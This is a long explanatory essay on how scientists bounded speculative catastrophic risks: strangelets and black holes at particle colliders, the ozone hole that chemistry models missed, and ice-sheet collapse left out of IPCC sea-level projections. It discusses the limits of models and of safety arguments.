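Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, which are heavier. Identical quarks can't share a quantum state, so in a large lump of ordinary quarks, many must occupy high-energy states. Turning some of them into strange quarks would make low-energy states available, and the energy saved might outweigh the extra mass. A small lump of this matter, called a strangelet, could then be more stable than an ordinary nucleus.

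A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), at about 0.3 billionths of a gram the growing strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth, and it might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

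The Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for strange matter to be dangerous. It must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do harm, their stable form must be negatively charged, and collisions must be able to make them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely and considered the theoretical case against a disaster sufficient. Dar and colleagues were less willing to rely on theory, because physicists couldn't calculate the forces between quarks well enough to decide whether strangelets are stable.

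### Black holes that fail to evaporate

Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be at most about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to form a black hole. Such calculations assume that gravity follows the same law at tiny distances as at larger ones. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's theoretical reasons for thinking that accelerators of the time couldn't make black holes.

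In some newer theories, space has extra dimensions that extend only a tiny distance. Within that distance, gravity grows faster as objects approach each other. In ordinary spacetime, with three dimensions of space and one of time, halving the distance makes gravity four times as strong. With two extra dimensions of space, it would make gravity 16 times as strong. If gravity does grow this way, the LHC could concentrate enough energy to make microscopic black holes.

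Nearly all physicists expect such a black hole to vanish within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by emitting Hawking radiation. But Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, acknowledge that Stephen Hawking's original derivation relied on assumptions that apparently don't hold. Other derivations reach the same result, and quantum mechanics gives a more general reason to expect it, since a heavy object decays unless a conserved quantity prevents it. Giddings and Mangano find these arguments very strong, but they suppose that all of them are wrong and calculate the worst a stable black hole could do.

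### Collisions that have already happened

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth and other bodies. At full power, the LHC was to collide protons with a total energy of 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to produce an equivalent collision with a stationary proton, and some cosmic rays have over 1,000 times that energy. From the figures in Giddings and Mangano, the Earth has undergone about 10²² such collisions if the cosmic rays are protons, while the LHC would produce about 10¹⁷. The Earth's total is therefore about 100,000 times the LHC's, or about 1,800 times if the cosmic rays are iron nuclei.

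If the equivalent of an experiment has occurred in nature 100,000 times without a disaster, the chance of disaster in one more run is probably no more than a few in 100,000. More collisions without a disaster lower this limit. The Moon is useful for studying strangelets because it has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its heavy nuclei directly. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei have collided on its surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

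This reasoning works without a complete theory of quarks or gravity, as long as the natural collisions match the artificial ones in every way that affects the danger. People who worry about advanced AI have no comparable natural record.

### Why slow products weaken the argument

An important difference between natural and artificial collisions is how fast their products move. Collider beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so they can leave a new object almost at rest. A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, much as a lorry that hits a parked car carries the wreckage along.

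A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. Dar and colleagues estimate that it would have a fair chance of surviving such a collision only below about a tenth of the speed of light. If collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair, those made on the Moon would move fast enough to shatter, while those made at RHIC could survive. The Moon's survival would then be no evidence that RHIC is safe.

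Black holes might pass straight through the Earth rather than shatter. An electrically charged black hole would slow down as it disturbed the atoms around it, and Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth could stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV. The Sun could stop far heavier ones. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity, and slowing it down would take roughly 3 million kilometres of material as dense as the Earth, over 200 times the Earth's diameter. Most black holes made at the LHC would escape too, but a few might move more slowly than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 km per second and stay.

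To repair the argument for strangelets, Dar and colleagues looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. When their momenta are almost equal and opposite, the products are slow, as in a collider. Let p be the probability that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous slow strangelet. The calculation then has four steps:

- Over 10 billion years, collisions in space would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre.
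- A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.
- In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year.
- Each destroyed star would look roughly like a supernova. Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years and would have noticed if strangelets added half as many again, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

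RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet would be at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the planned ten years.

Jaffe and colleagues also describe how this limit could fail. A strangelet might live longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to do harm at RHIC, but decay before the gas around it formed a star. They were not worried by such possibilities, because an assumption that gets around the astronomical limit doesn't make strangelets more likely to appear. That is a good reason to think the danger is remote, but it means the case for safety again depends on theory.

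### Dense stars as a test

A white dwarf, the remnant of a star that has used up its fuel, packs about the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth. A neutron star is denser still. The rough formula that gives 3 million kilometres for the Earth implies that a neutral black hole would slow down within a couple of kilometres in the core of a dense white dwarf and within about a tenth of a millimetre in a neutron star. Giddings and Mangano find, in a fuller calculation, that white dwarfs of one solar mass can stop the black holes that matter most for the Earth's safety, though the heaviest ones in seven dimensions require about 1.1 solar masses.

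They then compare how long a trapped black hole would take to consume the Earth with how long it would take to consume a star. They assume the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the star, so that no uncertainty makes the collider look safer than it is.

| Dimensions of spacetime | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
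| 5, extreme case | A few hundred thousand years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | About 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few billion years, so only the first two rows would matter to anyone on Earth. In those two cases, white dwarfs should have disappeared within thousands of years, but astronomers have found suitable ones more than a billion years old.

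The argument also covers more complicated arrangements of the extra dimensions. It depends on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which gravity follows its ordinary law. If this radius is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take billions of years to grow dangerous inside the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two limits applies at any crossover radius.

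White dwarfs make good detectors only if cosmic rays reach them with their energy intact. Charged particles lose energy in strong magnetic fields, so Giddings and Mangano list eight massive white dwarfs with weak fields. Even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, the worst case for their argument, such a star would trap over 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

Neutron stars have much stronger magnetic fields. But many orbit a companion star, and cosmic rays that strike the companion could make neutral black holes that pass through the field unaffected. This part of the argument is weaker because it requires either enough protons among the highest-energy cosmic rays or a flux of neutrinos that nobody had yet measured. The Earth's safety depends little on it, though, because neutron stars are needed mainly for cases in which a black hole would take about 100 billion years to grow inside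 the Earth.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice et al., 2008), CERN's safety report of the same month, updated a 2003 study and again found no danger. It relied on the survival of astronomical bodies, including white dwarfs and neutron stars. By then, data from RHIC had also put a tight limit on how many strangelets the LHC's collisions of heavy nuclei could make, because the particles RHIC produced closely matched simple thermodynamic models. Mangano, a CERN physicist, co-wrote both this report and the black-hole study, so the two were not independent checks.

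### Whether the limits were low enough

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to how the strangelet reviews interpreted their numbers. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplies each upper limit on the probability of disaster by the world population of 6 billion. The table shows the results for ten years of RHIC.

| Upper limit | Probability | Expected deaths at that probability |
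|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues concluded from their main limit, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But a risk that high would mean a 63% chance of at least one disaster over that period. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and his co-authors said that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised them, they withdrew such remarks and tightened their limits by a factor of ten. Kent believed that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

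The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit on the expected toll from RHIC, not an estimate, and Kent stresses that the real risk could be exactly zero. He asks whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the limit. If they wouldn't, the limit alone can't justify going ahead, and they need other evidence. He deliberately left open whether the theoretical arguments provided that evidence.

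Kent also suggested a possible limit on acceptable risk. British radiation policy called for keeping the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. If the same rule applies to an accident that kills 6 billion, the acceptable chance falls in proportion, to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the lives of future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²². Kent partly accepts the objection that this ignores the benefits of the research. He replies that benefits might justify a risk but can't make it negligible, and that nobody had defended RHIC on those grounds.

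Scientists usually have good reason to ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent points out that even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe. He recommends assigning a separate team to look for flaws in the safety case.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

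Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this chance of error. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) = P(X|A)P(A), and the same holds for "not A". Substituting gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

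A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the overall probability of catastrophe, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about 1.001 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

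Making the report's figure smaller barely lowers the total probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If that figure replaced one in a billion in the example, the total would fall only from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million.

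Retraction rates give some evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, and Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also count about 30 steps in the strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

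An argument can fail because of a flaw in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin, for example, used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His arithmetic was correct, but the estimate was wrong because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. The Castle Bravo designers knew the relevant theory but left a reaction out of their model.

The formula's result depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is itself a guess. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in ten, the total would be one in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, but they argue that the LHC report left too much risk unexamined. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being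 flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could assume so low a value without a substantial argument.

A plausible value for P(X|not A) depends on how much A covers. If A covers only the white-dwarf calculation, P(X|not A) could be far below 0.15%, because a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, a failure of Hawking radiation and some way for the black hole to lose its charge. If A instead means that at least one of these protections works, the Earth would be exposed if A were false, but P(not A) should be much smaller.

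This is why several independent arguments are better than one very precise argument. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, all three fail only once in a million cases. A one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three would raise the chance that they all fail to about one in 10,000. Kent warns that the arguments about strangelets could share a mistake, because the astronomical limits also rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and move.

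### Survival as biased evidence

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected another flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), they point out that nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed long ago. Even if cosmic disasters destroyed most planets, everyone alive would live on one that had survived. Observers on Earth are therefore certain to find that it has survived, whether such disasters are common or rare, so its long survival has a likelihood ratio of 1. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

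The same bias affects the colliders' own safety record. Even without that bias, the record would be weak evidence about black holes, because a black hole that needed tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth could still be too small to notice.

The simplest remedy is to look at objects whose destruction wouldn't have killed us. The other planets still pull on each other with their full gravity, and some stars are over 10 billion years old. The white dwarfs in the black-hole argument also qualify, as long as their destruction wouldn't have destroyed the Earth too.

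This remedy fails for vacuum decay, a third disaster that the Brookhaven review considered. Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent collision might start a transition to a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light, so we couldn't see it destroy something else before it reached us. The limit that Jaffe and colleagues put on this risk therefore relies entirely on our survival. They get 2 × 10⁻³⁶ by comparing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions with about 10⁴⁷ natural ones whose effects could have reached us.

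Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay reaches a typical region of space once every τ billion years on average, the chance that the region is still intact after t billion years is e^(−t/τ). If τ is small, few planets form late, so most observers live on planets that formed early.

For example, suppose nature would form equal numbers of habitable planets at 4.1 and 9.1 billion years if there were no disasters. If τ is 1 billion years, the later group would have e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, as many observers as the earlier one. If τ is 10 billion years, it would have 61% as many. Our living on a late planet is therefore evidence against frequent disasters. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, so disasters strike a given region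 at most about once in a billion years. They use the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, which limits the risk from colliders to 10⁻¹² a year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replies that Earth's formation date is no evidence about most kinds of disaster. A black hole can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. Early and late planets must survive equally long for observers to evolve, so the disaster rate reduces both groups by the same factor and doesn't change their ratio. He is right, but this barely affects the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which uses formation dates only for vacuum decay, because vacuum decay would prevent later planets from forming.

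Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural disasters would happen only ten times as often as those caused by colliders. This raises the limit from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Nobody had shown that those assumptions have less than about a one in a trillion chance of being true, which would be necessary to keep the lower limit.

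## The ozone hole that the models missed

Particle physicists could check their theories against the natural record left by cosmic rays, but nobody had such a record for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the synthetic gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists had to rely on models to predict whether CFCs would thin the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. The models correctly identified chlorine from CFCs as a danger, but they were badly wrong about how much ozone it would destroy, where and how soon.

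### What the models contained

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, between about 12 and 50 km, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chemists showed in 1974 that these atoms can destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can destroy more ozone. It stops only when it becomes part of a "reservoir", a compound that doesn't attack ozone. The main reservoirs are hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂).

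Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who helped to explain the ozone hole, describes in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (1999) why this theory predicted little damage. Reactions among gases do the most harm near 40 km, but most ozone lies between 10 and 30 km, so even a severe loss at 40 km thins the whole layer only slightly. The theory also gave no reason to expect greater losses over Antarctica.

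The simplest models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air that mixes only up and down. Others also included differences by latitude. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues), a chapter of the 1985 international ozone assessment, shows how one American group's forecasts changed over a decade. The group always assumed that CFC emissions would stay at their 1974 level.

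| Year of calculation | Predicted eventual loss of total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 14% |
| 1977 | 7% |
| 1979 | 19% |
| 1981 | 5% |
| 1984 | 4% |
| 1985 | 7% |

The forecasts changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates and finding new reactions. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reports that the US National Research Council also raised its official estimate of ozone loss, from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979. By 1984 the estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. All these figures describe losses after many decades of emissions, and scientists expected to observe the first few per cent only in the twenty-first century.

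Modellers also tried to measure their own uncertainty. One team ran a model 329 times with reaction rates drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and got an average ozone loss of 6.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. When the team kept only runs that matched measurements of three gases at 25 km, the average fell to 3.0% and the standard deviation to 2.2 points. The narrower spread made the forecast look more reliable, but every run used the same list of reactions. Johnston and colleagues acknowledged that uncertainties due to unknown factors "cannot be quantified".

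Yet chemists already knew of the most important missing reaction, in which the two reservoirs react and release chlorine. Johnston and colleagues listed it among several reactions that are very slow between gases but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment. They thought it might also happen on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, but they had too little data to include it.

One laboratory team had tested the reaction on walls coated with sulphuric acid and found it too slow to matter, according to *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), a summary of research that CFC manufacturers paid for. Another team in the same summary planned to use large chambers so that reactions on the walls would interfere less with its measurements of gases. Chemists first tested the reaction on ice in 1987. As with lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo bomb, experts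 had left out a reaction that they could have written down.

### The record from Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone regularly at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since 1957 (Farman, 1977, *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*). Its observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths it absorbs weakly. The comparison gives the total ozone overhead in Dobson units (DU). At sea-level pressure and 0°C, 100 DU of pure ozone would form a layer 1 mm thick.

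A long record can reveal a trend only if the instruments stay consistent. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), Farman says he and a colleague recalculated the whole series up to 1976. They didn't send the instruments abroad for calibration, because the journey could do more harm than good. When a spring reading jumped, they checked it against the temperature of the lower stratosphere, which normally rose and fell with ozone. If the two disagreed, they went back to the original notebooks.

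*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, May 1985) reported that spring ozone had fallen considerably. October values had dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time in 1983. By 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Johnston and colleagues had just enough time to add a note to their chapter comparing the reported losses of 5% to 30%, depending on the season, with the 2% to 3% that a model gave over the pole.

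Farman and colleagues criticised treating single-column models for 30° north as if they described the whole globe. They suspected chlorine, partly because the winds in the lower stratosphere didn't seem to have changed. Later work replaced their explanation, which centred on the balance between two nitrogen oxides.

### Whether NASA's software discarded the evidence

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Gavin (2017) corrects a popular story about those measurements, after admitting to having often told it. In that story, NASA's software rejected the low readings as errors, and NASA found the hole only after the British paper prompted it to look again.

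Bhartia and McPeters, who were members of the NASA team, describe the events in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software interpreted readings by comparing them with 21 standard ozone profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 DU. It couldn't reliably interpret values far below that range, so it flagged anything under 180 DU without deleting it. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't reach the October 1983 data until mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters say the team noticed the flags within hours.

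The team then looked for a ground measurement to check the satellite against. The South Pole station reported about 300 DU, roughly twice the satellite's values. The team had long trusted that station, but its figures were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Halley's readings weren't in the international archive. New South Pole data confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary to a conference the following August. Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

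The two groups had nearly made contact in October 1983, when Jonathan Shanklin, Farman's co-author, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley. But his letter went to a centre that didn't run the satellite instruments, and nobody had processed that month's data yet.

Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in defending their team. A reader's comment under Gavin's post quotes Farman's harsher view, that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data while nobody was looking. But the December 1984 summary supports the team's claim that it knew of the low values before the British paper appeared. The standard profiles came from an atmosphere without an ozone hole, which did leave the software with a blind spot. The flags exposed it, and a faulty ground check caused much of the remaining delay.

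### How clouds release chlorine

In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed that the missing chemistry happens on clouds. With the corrections that other researchers soon added, it works as follows:

1. During the polar night the air over Antarctica cools, and strong winds circling the continent keep most warmer air out.
2. Below about −73°C, clouds form at heights of 12 to 25 km. Their particles contain water and nitric acid.
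3. On the particles, the two reservoirs react: HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays behind. This removes the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise turn active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.
4. When the Sun returns at the end of winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms. These attack ozone and become chlorine monoxide (ClO).
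5. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at this height, so the usual second step is slow. Instead, two ClO molecules join together, and sunlight splits the pair and frees the chlorine to attack again.

The last step causes about 75% of the ozone loss, and reactions involving bromine cause about 20%. Solomon and colleagues had relied on a different cycle that couldn't destroy enough ozone early enough in spring. Luisa and Mario Molina described the ClO pairs in 1987.

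The clouds explain why the models so badly underestimated the ozone loss from the same amount of chlorine. They raise ClO to about 100 times the level that gas chemistry alone would produce. Because two ClO molecules have to meet to form a pair, pairs can form up to 100², or 10,000, times as fast. At the measured ClO levels, nearly all the ozone near 20 km can disappear in 40 to 60 days.

A worst-case calculation would have come closer than the models did. Modellers could have assumed that the reservoirs hold no chlorine, instead of estimating how much they hold. This would have shown that much larger losses were possible, but the estimate could still have been too low, because nobody had yet described the ClO pairs.

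There were also clues that something was missing from the models. Robert Falcon Scott had described an iridescent Antarctic cloud in his diary in 1911, and satellites had observed such clouds in detail by 1982. In the late 1970s John Noxon found a steep, unexplained drop in nitrogen dioxide near the poles. Solomon argues that scientists might have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood that drop.

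### What the aircraft measured in 1987

There were two main alternatives to the cloud theory. According to one, the returning sunlight warmed the lower stratosphere, so the air rose and drew up ozone-poor air from below. According to the other, nitrogen oxides produced by high solar activity in the early 1980s caused the loss. Bowman (1986) also argued from satellite data that changes in circulation had contributed to the decline.

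Each theory predicted something different about gases other than ozone. In August and September 1987, the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment flew instruments south from Chile into the cold air over Antarctica, at heights up to about 20 km. These flights, together with measurements from the ground and balloons, let scientists distinguish between the theories.

| Explanation | Prediction for the Antarctic spring | What scientists found |
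|---|---|---|
| Rising air | Air moves upwards and brings gases from below | Nitrous oxide and other tracers showed that the air was sinking |
| Solar activity | More nitrogen oxides, with the greatest ozone loss high up | Unusually low nitrogen oxides, with the loss between 12 and 25 km |
| Chlorine released on clouds | Abundant ClO and few nitrogen oxides in the cold air | ClO near one part per billion, about 100 times the level from gas chemistry alone |

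ClO rose steeply where the aircraft crossed into the cold air, in the same region where ozone was disappearing, and there was enough of it to account for the speed of the loss. The matching location alone would have been weaker evidence, because many properties of the air change at that boundary. Solomon also notes that winter temperatures had hardly fallen before the ozone loss began each September, so the later cooling was mostly a result of the hole.

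Researchers could correct the models because the damage was partial, returned every spring and left measurable chemical traces. A danger that appears only once, at full scale, would not give them that chance. The case is also famous because the models failed, so it can't show how often models fail this badly.

### What governments knew when they signed

Governments had agreed the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation on ozone, in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying. Ground measurements in 1986 had pointed to chlorine as the cause, but the flights had not yet confirmed it. The treaty committed industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Governments agreed to phase them out completely only in 1990, after the cause was clear.

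Governments called the controls precautionary measures in the treaty's preamble. There was a case for precaution even without the cloud chemistry, because chlorine destroys ozone, and CFCs carry it to the stratosphere and last a very long time. CFC-11, one of the most common, has a lifetime of about 50 years, so if emissions stopped, 37% of it would still be in the air after 50 years and 14% after a century. In single-column models with emissions growing by 3% a year, ozone fell by 10% after 70 years and was still falling fast.

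Even small losses mattered for health. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a National Academy of Sciences estimate that each 1% drop in ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer. At that rate, a 5% loss would cause 60,000 to 150,000.

Sources disagree about how much the hole influenced the signing. Bhartia and McPeters say it arguably had no direct influence, though it greatly helped the public and policymakers accept the later phase-out. ENN's *NASA data aids ozone hole's journey to recovery* says the discovery gave the discussions urgency. Both can be true, because negotiators could feel the urgency without a model that explained the hole.

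### The case for waiting

Manufacturers took the theory seriously but wanted more evidence before regulation. Block and colleagues set out this position in June 1985, arguing that international agreement had to rest on "convincing measurements and evaluations, not theory alone", and that there was time to make those measurements without significant risk. The companies had started funding research in 1972, two years before anyone linked CFCs to ozone loss, and had put about $16.9 million into projects. Jacobs reports that a British government review also doubted the significance of estimates of ozone loss.

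Much of this was reasonable. The forecasts had varied between 4% and 19% for the same emissions. If carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide also increased, single-column models predicted anywhere from a slight gain in ozone to a loss of 3.5%, so even the direction of change was uncertain. The manufacturers were also right that measurements could settle the question, as the 1987 flights largely did.

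The weak point was the manufacturers' claim that there was time, because it depended on the same models they considered too uncertain to justify regulation. A 1981 industry assessment in the archive of the UN Environment Programme cited calculations that showed no significant change in ozone until after 2000. But a model that omits an important reaction can underestimate a danger as easily as exaggerate it. When the manufacturers repeated in June 1985 that there was time, about a third of the spring ozone over Halley had already gone.

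The models also influenced where people looked for ozone loss. Block and colleagues endorsed recommendations that included a new monitoring programme near 40 km, where the models predicted the largest percentage losses. Measurements taken only at that height would have missed the ozone hole, which forms below 25 km.

Restricting CFCs by mistake would also have been much easier for governments to reverse than waiting by mistake. Factories could start making the gases again if the theory turned out to be wrong, but nobody had a practical way to take them back out of the air if it was right.

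## Ice-sheet collapse in sea-level projections

Glaciologists in the 2000s knew that their models left out ice-sheet collapse and could see early signs of it in satellite measurements, but they still couldn't compute it. Ozone modellers, by contrast, had left out reactions that they thought were slow or had too little data on. John Mercer had warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen (2007) recalls that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than him. Nearly thirty years later, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had to decide what number to publish for a process that nobody could simulate.

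### How an ice sheet loses ice

Snow that falls on an ice sheet packs down into ice, which spreads outwards under its own weight. Some ice melts at the surface, but Antarctica loses most of its ice where the sheet flows into the sea and breaks off as icebergs or melts from below. Snowfall and surface melting depend mainly on the weather, so climate models can help estimate them. How fast the ice flows depends on conditions under it and at its edge, which are much harder to observe.

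A glacier that reaches the sea rests on the bed until the water is deep enough to float it. The point where it begins to float is the grounding line, and the floating part beyond it is an ice shelf. Floating ice already displaces its own weight in water, so losing a shelf hardly changes sea level directly. But a shelf that presses against islands or the sides of a bay holds back the glaciers behind it. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up.

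Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet lies on a bed below sea level, and much of that bed gets deeper inland. This could lead to marine ice-sheet instability, in which a retreating grounding line moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, so the glacier thins, more of it floats, and the grounding line retreats again. In a standard simplified theory, the flow across the grounding line grows with nearly the fifth power of the ice thickness, so a 10% increase in thickness increases the flow by more than 50%. The retreat can continue until the grounding line reaches a rise in the bed or an ice shelf slows the flow.

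Marine ice-cliff instability is a newer and more disputed hypothesis. If an ice shelf collapses quickly, it can leave a bare cliff at the front of the glacier. A very tall cliff can't support its own weight, so it breaks and exposes the ice behind it. Where the bed deepens inland, the next cliff may be at least as tall. Ice is about 11% less dense than seawater, so ice resting on a bed 1,000 m below sea level must rise at least 120 m above the water or it would float.

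Ice-sheet models of the 2000s could calculate slow flow, but they didn't capture the sudden collapse of ice shelves or the support that shelves give to glaciers. Their users had long doubted their results for periods shorter than tens of thousands of years. *The IPCC sea level numbers* (Rahmstorf, 2007) reports that the models had the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets gaining enough ice between 1993 and 2003 to lower the sea by 0.1 mm a year, whereas measurements showed them losing enough to raise it by about 0.4 mm a year.

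### The range for the 2090s

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions and on the model. The heading above the figures described them as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Rahmstorf breaks down the central estimate for the scenario with the most warming:

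| Contribution | Rise by 2095 (cm) |
|---|---|
| Seawater expanding as it warms | 28 |
| Mountain glaciers and small ice caps | 12 |
| Surface melting minus snowfall on Greenland and Antarctica | −3 |
| Ice flow, if it continues at the 1993–2003 rate | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

The two ice sheets together contribute nothing to this total, although West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m.

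IPCC (2007) also calculated two alternatives to steady ice flow. If the recent speed-up faded over about a century, sea level would rise 2 cm less. If it grew in proportion to global temperature, the top of the projected range would be 10 to 20 cm higher. The IPCC had no model linking ice flow to temperature, so the second figure was only an illustration, and it said it couldn't judge how likely any of the three cases was. The *Summary for Policymakers* adds that "larger values cannot be excluded". Elsewhere, the assessment states that models of key processes behind rapid ice loss "do not yet exist".

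This was a labelled gap, meaning that the contribution was unknown and readers had to allow for it themselves. An estimate of zero would have meant that somebody had examined the process and concluded that it would contribute nothing. The IPCC's own examples suggest that the gap was lopsided, since the alternatives lowered the result by 2 cm or raised it by up to 20 cm.

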